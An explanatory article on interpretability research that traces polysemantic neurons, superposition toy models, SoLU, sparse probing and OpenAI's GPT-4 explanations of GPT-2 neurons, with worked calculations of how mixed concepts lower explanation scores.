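# Decomposing polysemantic neurons into sparse features for automated interpretation

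## Neurons, features and automated explanation

Automated interpretation uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. It is part of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The obvious parts to describe are neurons, small units that each output a single number. A description might be "times of day" or "television shows". In 2023 OpenAI ran the method on every neuron of its older model GPT-2, and most of the descriptions were poor. Many researchers attributed this to the neurons themselves, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text that no short phrase covers. They therefore trained a second network to re-express the neurons' activity in a larger set of units, called features, and described those instead. Much of the field adopted this approach. In October and November 2026, however,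 researchers at the company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported that most neurons can be understood directly.

### What a neuron computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes an output and adds it back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector is a few hundred numbers long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones.

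Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call "feed-forward layers". Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers process each token's vector separately and contain the neurons in question.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, give a handy picture of what one such neuron does. It has an input vector **k**, which they call the key, and an output vector **v**, the value. Both are as long as the residual stream, and both stay fixed once training ends. When a token arrives with the stream vector **x**, the neuron multiplies **x** and **k** entry by entry and sums the products. The sum is large when **x** points the same way as **k**. A simple function called ReLU then turns any negative sum into zero, and the number that remains is the neuron's activation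 on that token:

a = ReLU(**x** · **k**)

The neuron adds **v**, scaled by a, to the stream. The output of a whole layer of n neurons is the sum of these contributions, plus a constant:

output = a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + … + aₙ**v**ₙ + constant

A neuron's key determines when it activates, and its value determines what it adds. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, one neuron in layer 13 was most active on text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". For a neuron in layer 15, the value vector's top-ranked word was "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most. Such close matches were the exception, and in the lower ten layers the value vectors hardly predicted the next word at all.

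That model has 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, four times the length of its residual stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this ratio as typical. A layer's activation vector lists its 4,096 activations for one token in order. On a typical token, between 10% and 50% of the entries were above zero, so hundreds of neurons were adding to the residual stream at once.

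We can think of the activation vector as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one for each neuron. A direction in that space can combine several neurons in fixed proportions, such as a lot of neuron 12, a little of neuron 700 and a negative amount of neuron 3,051. In this literature, "feature" mostly means a direction of this kind that researchers find by training a second model and use instead of a neuron as the unit of explanation.

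Individual neurons are still a reasonable place to start looking for the network's natural parts, if it has any. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the weights that touch it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful. The same is not true inside an MLP layer. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it and undoing the rotation afterwards would give a different result.

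Many newer models replace a neuron's single key with two input vectors, a "gate" and an "up" vector. The neuron's activation is the gate reading, passed through a smoother relative of ReLU, multiplied by the up reading. If the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for a unit of this newer kind, which still has one activation per token. The neuron also still adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

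### Too many units to label by hand

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the GPT-2 work, gives a practical reason for describing neurons one at a time. It may be hard to tell from a model's outputs alone whether the model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of interpretation to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hope it could explain known safety problems and perhaps reveal unnoticed ones.

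*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argues for interpreting models unit by unit. As models grow, the space of their possible internal states grows exponentially, and nobody can search or list all of it. It becomes manageable only if it breaks into separate components that people can understand one by one. Labeling the components also makes the connections between them understandable. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and reported that its detectors for wheels and windows combine to form a car detector. A circuit is a group of connected units, like these, that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation.

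InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and Distill, the online journal that published the project, thought a group effort could tackle that many. Language models are harder to label by hand. Geva and colleagues tried it on a model with 65,536 neurons. They picked 160 neurons at random, ten per layer, collected the 25 pieces of training text on which each neuron was most active, and asked graduate students to find patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. However, the sample covered only about a quarter of one percent of the model's neurons, and each label relied on a single student's judgement.

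GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons. Qwen3-8B, a small model by 2026 standards, has 442,368, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues the effects of increasing or decreasing each neuron's activation. (The "8B" refers to the model's roughly eight billion parameters, or individual weights.) Examining each of Qwen3-8B's neurons for ten minutes would take one person about 37 years of full-time work.

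To avoid the labour of explaining neurons by hand, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. They also automatically scored each explanation by how well the neuron's real activations could be predicted from the text alone. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

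### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A monosemantic neuron responds to one kind of input that a person can describe. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of a "grandmother neuron", which would respond only to grandmothers. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the neuron was detecting some property these share, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites the neuron as strongly as possible. Any shared property should have appeared in the images, but they showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. AISafety.info gives sleekness as an example of a possible shared property.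 A neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but experiments of this kind turned up only cats and cars.

Language models seemed to have such neurons too. Bricken and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a phrase that covers all four and nothing else. An explainer shown mostly Korean examples would presumably write "Korean text", which would be wrong whenever the neuron fired on a citation.

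Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron with five meanings that feeds into another neuron with five meanings. The single weight between them represents 25 possible links between meanings, which nobody can consider separately. A circuit of such neurons is nearly unreadable, even with a complete list of each neuron's meanings.

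The term "polysemantic" is harder to apply than it looks from the cat-and-car neuron. One of the neurons that Geva and colleagues' students labelled responds to military text ending in "base" or "bases", which could count as one concept or as a topic plus a word. Tigges and colleagues warn that whether a neuron is judged polysemantic can depend on what the researcher counts as a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated at first may turn out to share a regularity. Even the classic examples are now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote both *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 study, argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread them.

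A neuron's responses to both cats and cars can be observed in the data, but superposition, the usual explanation for them, is a hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in several features.

### The claim

In late 2023 Scott Alexander wrote *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to explain Bricken and colleagues' results to a general audience. He opened by warning that he might "just barely, sort of understand this", but he stated a view common at the time more bluntly than the technical papers did.

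On this view, a network with superposition simulates a network with many more neurons, few of which are active at any moment. Alexander calls these simulated neurons, and each has a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues recovered them, or something like them, with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few features out of a large set.

Alexander's main example is feature 2663, which is active on the word "God" and raises the probability that the next token will be "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". The real neuron that contributes most to it is number 407. An automatically written summary says that this neuron fires mainly on non-English text, particularly accented Latin characters, and occasionally on HTML tags, but does not mention God. Alexander guessed that the neuron was impossible to summarize and that the summarizing model was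 finding meaning in patterns that had none.

Alexander then applied the same diagnosis to the GPT-2 study. He wrote that GPT-4's descriptions were a mixture of "intriguing results and random gibberish", and he attributed the gibberish to OpenAI's researchers not having mastered the technique of "projecting the real neurons into simulated neurons" and analysing those instead.

That sentence contains a diagnosis and a remedy, and they need separate tests.

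The descriptions may have failed because the neurons mixed several meanings. OpenAI named this polysemanticity as only one possibility, and added that a neuron might stand for a single concept that people have no word for. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, which suggests that the explainer may be part of the problem. If mixing is the cause, the same explainer should describe neurons with one meaning well and mixed neurons badly. If a more capable explainer, or permission to write a longer description, produces good descriptions of the neurons that had failed, then mixing was at most part of the problem.

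The proposed remedy for polysemantic neurons is to explain sparse features instead. The natural test is to take features and neurons from the same model, give both to the same explainer, and score the explanations in the same way. A better score for features would not quite settle whether the remedy works. Bricken and colleagues ask three things of a useful set of features. People must be able to say when each feature is active, its effect on the rest of the network must fit that description, and the features together must account for a good part of what the layer does. A set that met only the first requirement would be easy to interpret but might leave out much of the model.

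Whether neurons are polysemantic and whether sparse autoencoder features are better units for explanation are separate questions. Neurons could mix many unrelated concepts while the autoencoder still recovers the wrong units. Or a good enough explainer could describe neurons perfectly, and features could still score higher with a weak explainer only because each feature responds to a narrower range of inputs.

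## 2020 to 2022: why one neuron responds to unrelated inputs

In 2020 *Zoom In* suggested superposition as a reason why one neuron might respond to both cats and cars. This was then a conjecture about networks whose true features nobody knew. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained much smaller networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance, and showed that superposition occurs in those networks.

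A language model could predict text better if it represented more features than it has neurons, such as minor public figures, common phrases and file formats. If every feature needed its own neuron, the model would have to leave most of these out. Representing features as overlapping directions makes room for them. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that real networks are in some sense "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The imaginary larger network has one neuron per feature, and the real network squeezes the same activations into fewer neurons, with some errors.

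In this picture, a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues concede that this working definition is slightly circular.

The errors stay small only if the features are rare, so that few are active together, and their directions are nearly perpendicular, so that one active feature looks only slightly like another. The network also needs a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, to set the small false readings to zero.

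### Five features in two neurons

A network with five features and two neurons is enough to see all of this. Its input **x** is a list of five numbers between 0 and 1, the strengths of features A to E. The network compresses them into two numbers and then tries to rebuild the original five:

**h** = W**x**

**x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Training adjusts W and the constants **b** (the biases) to bring **x**′ as close to **x** as possible. The two hidden units have no ReLU, so their values can be negative, and "neuron" is a loose word for them.

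If the features are rare enough, the trained directions form a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The table gives the numbers for directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Only A active: read-out | Only A active: output | A and C active: read-out | A and C active: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
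| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 is positive for A, B and E, so someone who studied it alone would see it respond to three unrelated things.

If only A is active, at full strength, neuron 1 has the value 1 and neuron 2 has the value 0. To read out a feature, the network multiplies these values by the feature's own two entries and adds the products. The result is 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A ReLU alone would remove the negative readings but leave B and E slightly active. The bias of −0.31 brings those two down to zero as well, leaving only A active, at 0.69. Trained networks compensate for A's reduced value by making the directions slightly longer, but they cannot avoid losing A when it is weaker than 0.31.

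If A and C are both active, with B lying between them, each adds 0.31 to the read-out for B, while A and C largely cancel each other's read-outs. After the bias and the ReLU, the output contains B, which is absent, and neither A nor C, which are present. A better read-out would not help, because A and C together set the neurons to 0.19 and 0.59, the same values that B alone produces at a strength of 0.62.

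Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way, while neighbours such as A and B come out correctly. The failures matter more when features are often active together. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2% have two or more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs have two or more, and the pentagon is nearly useless.

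Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

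They also worked out why the nonlinearity is necessary. For a network without a ReLU, the error has two parts:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. If all five features have importance 1, keeping two and dropping three gives a loss of 3. The pentagon keeps all five, but its interference gives a loss of 7.5, so a linear network has a lower loss if it drops features. With the bias and the ReLU, and one feature active at full strength at a time, the interference vanishes. The only remaining error is that the active feature's output shrinks from 1 to 0.69, which gives a total loss of about 0.5 across the five features. Lengthening the directions reduces this loss further.

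*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a similar result for two features in a single dimension. A read-out with a ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both features as they become rarer, whereas every linear read-out leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

Feature directions can overlap much less in a large layer than in two dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, like the one in Geva and colleagues' model, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. It still matters that features are rarely active, because the overlaps add up. With 100 other features active at full strength, the combined interference on a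 read-out is typically about 0.16, and with 1,000 it is about 0.5.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes how features share a model's limited number of dimensions. Each feature takes up between zero and one dimension, and the total cannot exceed the number available. In the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions, each takes up two fifths of a dimension. In the paper's own models, many features got either a full dimension or nothing, depending on their importance.

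### Computing with mixed neurons

The pentagon network only stores features, whereas real MLP neurons also compute, and each has its own nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing this without interference between features takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When the features were frequent, each neuron responded to only one. When the features were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons.

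In between, some neurons represented a single feature, while others gave a large weight to one primary feature and smaller weights to secondary ones. The strongest activations of such a mixed neuron nearly all come from its primary feature, and the weaker ones come from a mixture. An automated explainer that sees only the neuron's top examples can therefore write a description that fits them but fails on most of its other activations.

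Overlap causes other problems. In the pentagon, the read-out for A has a weight of 1 on A, but also a stray weight of 0.31 on B and on E. An attacker can exploit such stray weights. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small malicious changes to the input. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called interference in the weights a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general and not just on one example.

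These experiments used artificial data, which the researchers designed so that features were rare and outnumbered the neurons. They show that training can produce superposition when it lowers the loss, but not that English text contains features of this kind. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their best evidence that superposition occurs in real models was that the toy networks reproduced the polysemantic neurons people had already seen. The strength of that evidence depends on how well other causes of polysemantic neurons can be ruled out.

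### Mixed neurons without superposition

In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan (2024) complained that researchers and grantmakers often treated superposition and polysemanticity as synonyms, and described three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

One explanation is that the features are no more numerous than the neurons but do not line up with them. Suppose two features each align with one of two neurons. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, one feature sets both neurons to 0.71, and the other sets them to 0.71 and −0.71. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features are still perpendicular, so they do not interfere. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by what neurons respond to.

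Training could produce polysemantic neurons for several reasons. It may stop at a good but not optimal solution, as it repeatedly did in Chan's small experiments. Making those networks much wider removed the errors but did not make the neurons any less polysemantic. Shi and colleagues' survey covers work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental" polysemanticity, where two features can land on the same neuron by chance at the random start of training. Training then strengthens the overlap, even if there are plenty of spare neurons.

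The computation may also call for a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

When a network's neurons respond to x + y or to x − y, a researcher who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both. The researcher may call these neurons polysemantic, although x + y is the quantity the network needs for its calculation.

Chan's second possibility is that some features are not directions. If the direction of an activation vector determines which feature is present and its length determines how strongly, then lengthening the vector should only strengthen that feature. Chan cites *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), from the company Conjecture, in which scaling up the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 changed the predicted label for an image from "cougar" to "fire screen". Chan still expected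 that directions could account for the vast majority of what networks do.

The third possibility is that there are no meaningful features to find. A network might memorise arbitrary data in something like binary code, where each digit helps identify thousands of items but has no meaning on its own. Chan thought the known constructions of such networks were too contrived to arise from training.

Chan had no demonstration of any of these in a real model, and believed that superposition probably does cause a substantial fraction of polysemanticity.

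Bricken and colleagues found that the objective language models train on also causes polysemanticity. To try to rule out superposition, they had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of context, always followed by "north", "south", "east" and "west" respectively. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, averaged over the contexts.

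A pure neuron turns on only before "north". In that quarter of cases, the model predicts the right word with certainty and its loss is zero. In the other three quarters, it has to spread its prediction over three words, and its loss is ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron instead turns on before either "north" or "south", the model always has two words left to choose between, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, even though a single active neuron leaves no room for overlapping directions.

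Some neurons may only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate such a neuron can share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" will activate on passages about rivers and passages about loans, so it can look as if it responds to two unrelated topics.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. If features outnumber neurons, no rotation can separate them. Researchers have to look for a larger set of directions and use the rarity of features to work out which few are active, which is what a sparse autoencoder attempts. If the features are only rotated, finding the rotation is enough. Chan noted that most methods for "disentangling" representations assume this easier case, so success with them is little evidence about superposition. If mixing lowers the loss, as in the four-word example, forcing neurons to be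 active less often will not make each one respond to a single feature. If features are not directions, no list of directions will recover them. A neuron that responds to one ambiguous word needs only a better description.

### An activation function for cleaner neurons

Another way out would be to train models that have less superposition to begin with. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried this three months before the toy-model paper by changing how MLP neurons activate. Ordinary models of the time used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The new function, SoLU, puts a softmax in place of the sigmoid:

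SoLU(**x**) = **x** · softmax(**x**)

A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers taking most of the total. When each activation is multiplied by its share, large activations suppress small ones in the same layer. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, unlike a feature on a single neuron.

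SoLU alone made neurons look much more interpretable, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole activation vector to a standard size.

Evaluators from the team then examined 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary models of matching sizes, without knowing which type of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The difference was smaller at the largest size, 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, where the share was 33% in the ordinary model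 and 42% in the SoLU model.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the LayerNorm had reintroduced superposition. SoLU shrinks a vector whose activity is spread out, but the LayerNorm scales it up again. Features that don't line up with neurons could then pass through as tiny activations and still affect the output at full size. To check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The sorting was informal and not blinded.

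The team took this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when the layer could not easily spread features over neurons and recovered when it could. The inference is loose because they had originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it may have improved performance partly for that reason. They also later lost confidence in the 35% and 60% figures as a measure of clean neurons. A neuron whose strongest activations fit one interpretation can still respond to many unrelated inputs at lower activation levels, as happens in the toy networks with primary and secondary features.

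### Concepts spread over a few neurons

If a model spreads a concept over several mixed neurons, the right small combination of neurons should recover it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested this with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons, sometimes one. The researchers probed for more than 100 properties in seven language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

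Gurnee and colleagues' clearest case is "social security", one of 21 compound words whose parts mean something different on their own. Several individual neurons seemed to detect such phrases almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The researchers then added up the activations of three neurons in the same early layer that respond to "social security". The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Each of the three neurons also responds to different unrelated phrases, so only "social security" activates all of them strongly.

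Phrases of this kind are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. Two such features are therefore never active at once, so they cannot cause the failure that A and C caused in the pentagon. Early layers also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a pentagon-like scheme predicts. The case for superposition depends on these weights and on the enormous number of phrases that are useful for a model to recognise. The 21 compound words alone would not be enough evidence, since they are far fewer than the neurons in a layer and could in principle have perpendicular directions.

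One neuron from this experiment shows how misleading top examples can be. It fires on many phrases, including "prime factors", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explainer that saw only those 20 would probably confidently describe the neuron as responding to a German word fragment.

In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The researchers thought these neurons were monosemantic but stressed that this is hard to prove, because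 a neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. If they are right, mixing is mainly a problem in the early layers.

A sparse probe can succeed even when the neurons are not mixed. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A model could represent this with three clean neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe would do badly with one neuron and well with three, just as with "social security". To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know what else each neuron responds to.

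## 2023: GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues could check only a few neurons at a time to see what else they responded to. In May 2023 OpenAI published its scored descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each.

### How the method works

GPT-4 writes a short description of a neuron (as the explainer), then predicts the neuron's activations from that description alone (as the simulator). If the predictions are accurate, the description has captured something about the neuron.

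OpenAI's researchers first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training text through the model and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron, they gave the explainer the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). They presented each excerpt as a list of tokens with a whole number from 0 to 10 beside each one. Ten stood for the highest activation recorded for that neuron, and negative activations became 0.

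The prompt also included a few worked examples with explanations that the researchers had written. One uses a sentence about the "sense of togetherness" in a town. The token "together" has activation 3, "ness" has 7, "town" has 1 and the other eight tokens have 0. The explanation is "phrases related to community".

The simulator then gets the explanation and a new excerpt without activations. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If it assigns 60% to 0, 30% to 5 and 10% to 10, the prediction is 2.5.

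The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in proportion, and about 0 if the explanation has nothing to do with the neuron. Suppose a simulator is given the explanation "phrases related to community" and predicts 6 for "together", 6 for "ness", 4 for "town" and 0 for everything else. All three nonzero predictions are wrong, but the score is 0.86 because they are high where the real activations are high.

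The score also depends on which excerpts the simulator has to predict. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain almost no activations to predict. Excerpts with the highest activations give little chance to catch a description that is too broad. OpenAI therefore scored each explanation on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) connect this choice to polysemanticity, since a mixed neuron may have no simple explanation that holds for all text but may still have one for its strongest activations.

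OpenAI checked the correlation score in two ways. Human raters generally preferred the explanations that scored higher. The other check replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the change in GPT-2's predictions when the neuron takes its simulated activations, and D(average) is the change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A score of 1 means the simulated neuron is as good as the real one, and 0 means it is no better than a constant. The two kinds of score tended to rise together, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which takes much less compute. But even an explanation that predicts a neuron's activations very well can miss much of what the neuron contributes. Explanations with a correlation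 of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.6 on the mixed excerpts and 0.3 on random text.

### Most explanations scored poorly

The average score was 0.15, according to the National Taiwan University lecture slides *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"). OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. For about 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, the explanation captured more than half of the variation in activations, which requires a correlation of about 0.7.

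OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting", but some of the others were more surprising. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists a neuron that responds to "had" only in hypothetical statements and another that responds to "together" only after "get".

Scores fell in later layers, and they fell steeply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. A simple explanation for the drop in later layers is that many early neurons respond to particular tokens, which are easy to name, while later neurons depend more on context. Mixing does not obviously explain this drop. OpenAI's highest scores were mostly in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had found the clearest signs of mixing in other models. In the middle layers of those models, they had found apparently clean neurons.

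Human contractors also wrote explanations, which scored 0.18 on average, only slightly better than GPT-4's. A better explainer alone would therefore probably not have made the method work well, as long as it used short descriptions based on a few excerpts and GPT-4 as the simulator. The contractors' low scores could mean that many neurons have no short description, that the contractors saw too little text, or that the simulator made poor use of good explanations.

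GPT-4 clearly missed simple explanations for some neurons. It described one neuron as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", an explanation that scored 0.14, close to the average. A human explained the same neuron as firing after a typing error. GPT-4 described another as finding numbers, ordinal terms and possessive constructions, but it fires where a pattern breaks, such as at the 5 in "1, 2, 3, 5". Each neuron has a short description, but both look polysemantic to anyone who reads only the tokens that activate them, because those tokens have little in common.

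OpenAI raised the scores by using more capable explainers and by training the models being explained with different activation functions. It also had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revise the explanation based on the neuron's real activations on them. The Taiwanese slides show why top excerpts are not enough. An explainer shown only excerpts where a neuron fires on "all" will write that the neuron responds to "all". If it is also shown sentences where "all" leaves the neuron inactive, it can correct this to "not all".

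Lee and colleagues tested whether the layout of the prompt was part of the problem. OpenAI's lists of tokens and numbers are hard to read and took up 2,338 tokens per prompt on average, while models could often take only about 4,000. Their simplest alternative showed the ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the two layouts scored about the same, at 0.121 and 0.124.

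They also rated explanations themselves without knowing which prompt had produced them. For neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, they gave GPT-4's explanations about 4.4 out of 5. But in their own automatic test, explanations for neurons chosen by the same rule scored only about 0.23, probably partly because they had to use a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator. An explanation can seem right to a person looking at highlighted text but give a simulator little information for predicting the neuron's activations.

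### What mixing does to a score

Scott Alexander blamed the poor descriptions on mixed neurons, which OpenAI had named as only one possible cause. OpenAI also pointed to a limit of the method, which described neurons by the text that activates them and ignored their effects. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, might be preparing a capital letter or counting sentences.

A calculation shows how much mixing alone could lower a score. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and on for a share p of all tokens. The tokens that turn it on divide equally among k unrelated concepts that never occur together. The explanation names one of these concepts, and the simulator, applying it perfectly, predicts "on" for a share q = p/k of all tokens.

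Both the neuron and the prediction are on for a share q of tokens, so their covariance is q − pq = q(1 − p). Their variances are p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

score = √[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ]

If the explanation instead covers everything the neuron responds to, but is so vague that it fits a larger share r of tokens, the same reasoning gives

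score = √[ p(1 − r) / (r(1 − p)) ]

The table shows the results for a neuron that is on for 20% of tokens.

| Explanation | Share of tokens it fits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all the neuron's concepts and nothing else | 20% | 1.00 |
| Names one of two concepts | 10% | 0.67 |
| Names one of five concepts | 4% | 0.41 |
| Names one of 36 concepts | 0.6% | 0.15 |
| Vague, covers all the concepts | 40% | 0.61 |
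| Vaguer still, covers all the concepts | 60% | 0.41 |

Mixing concepts lowers a neuron's score considerably, but a neuron would have to mix 36 equally common concepts to score as low as OpenAI's average. Geva and colleagues' students found 3.6 patterns per neuron in a different model, which would give a score of about 0.49. The students looked only at top examples and may have missed many patterns. But half of OpenAI's scoring excerpts also came from the neuron's strongest activations, where the concept in the explanation should be unusually common. Mixing should therefore have lowered scores less than the table suggests. Real activations also vary in strength, and simulators make mistakes. Both problems lower the scores of neurons with only one concept too, so a score of 0.15 is weak evidence that a neuron is mixed.

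The last two rows show why an explainer might give vague descriptions. For a neuron that responds to five concepts, a phrase covering all five scores higher than an exact description of one, as long as the phrase fits fewer than 60% of tokens. A list of all five would score higher than either, but OpenAI had asked for a short explanation. *NeuronScope* (2026), one of several later attempts at better descriptions, likewise attributes vague results to the use of a single description for each neuron.

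### Puzzles and better directions

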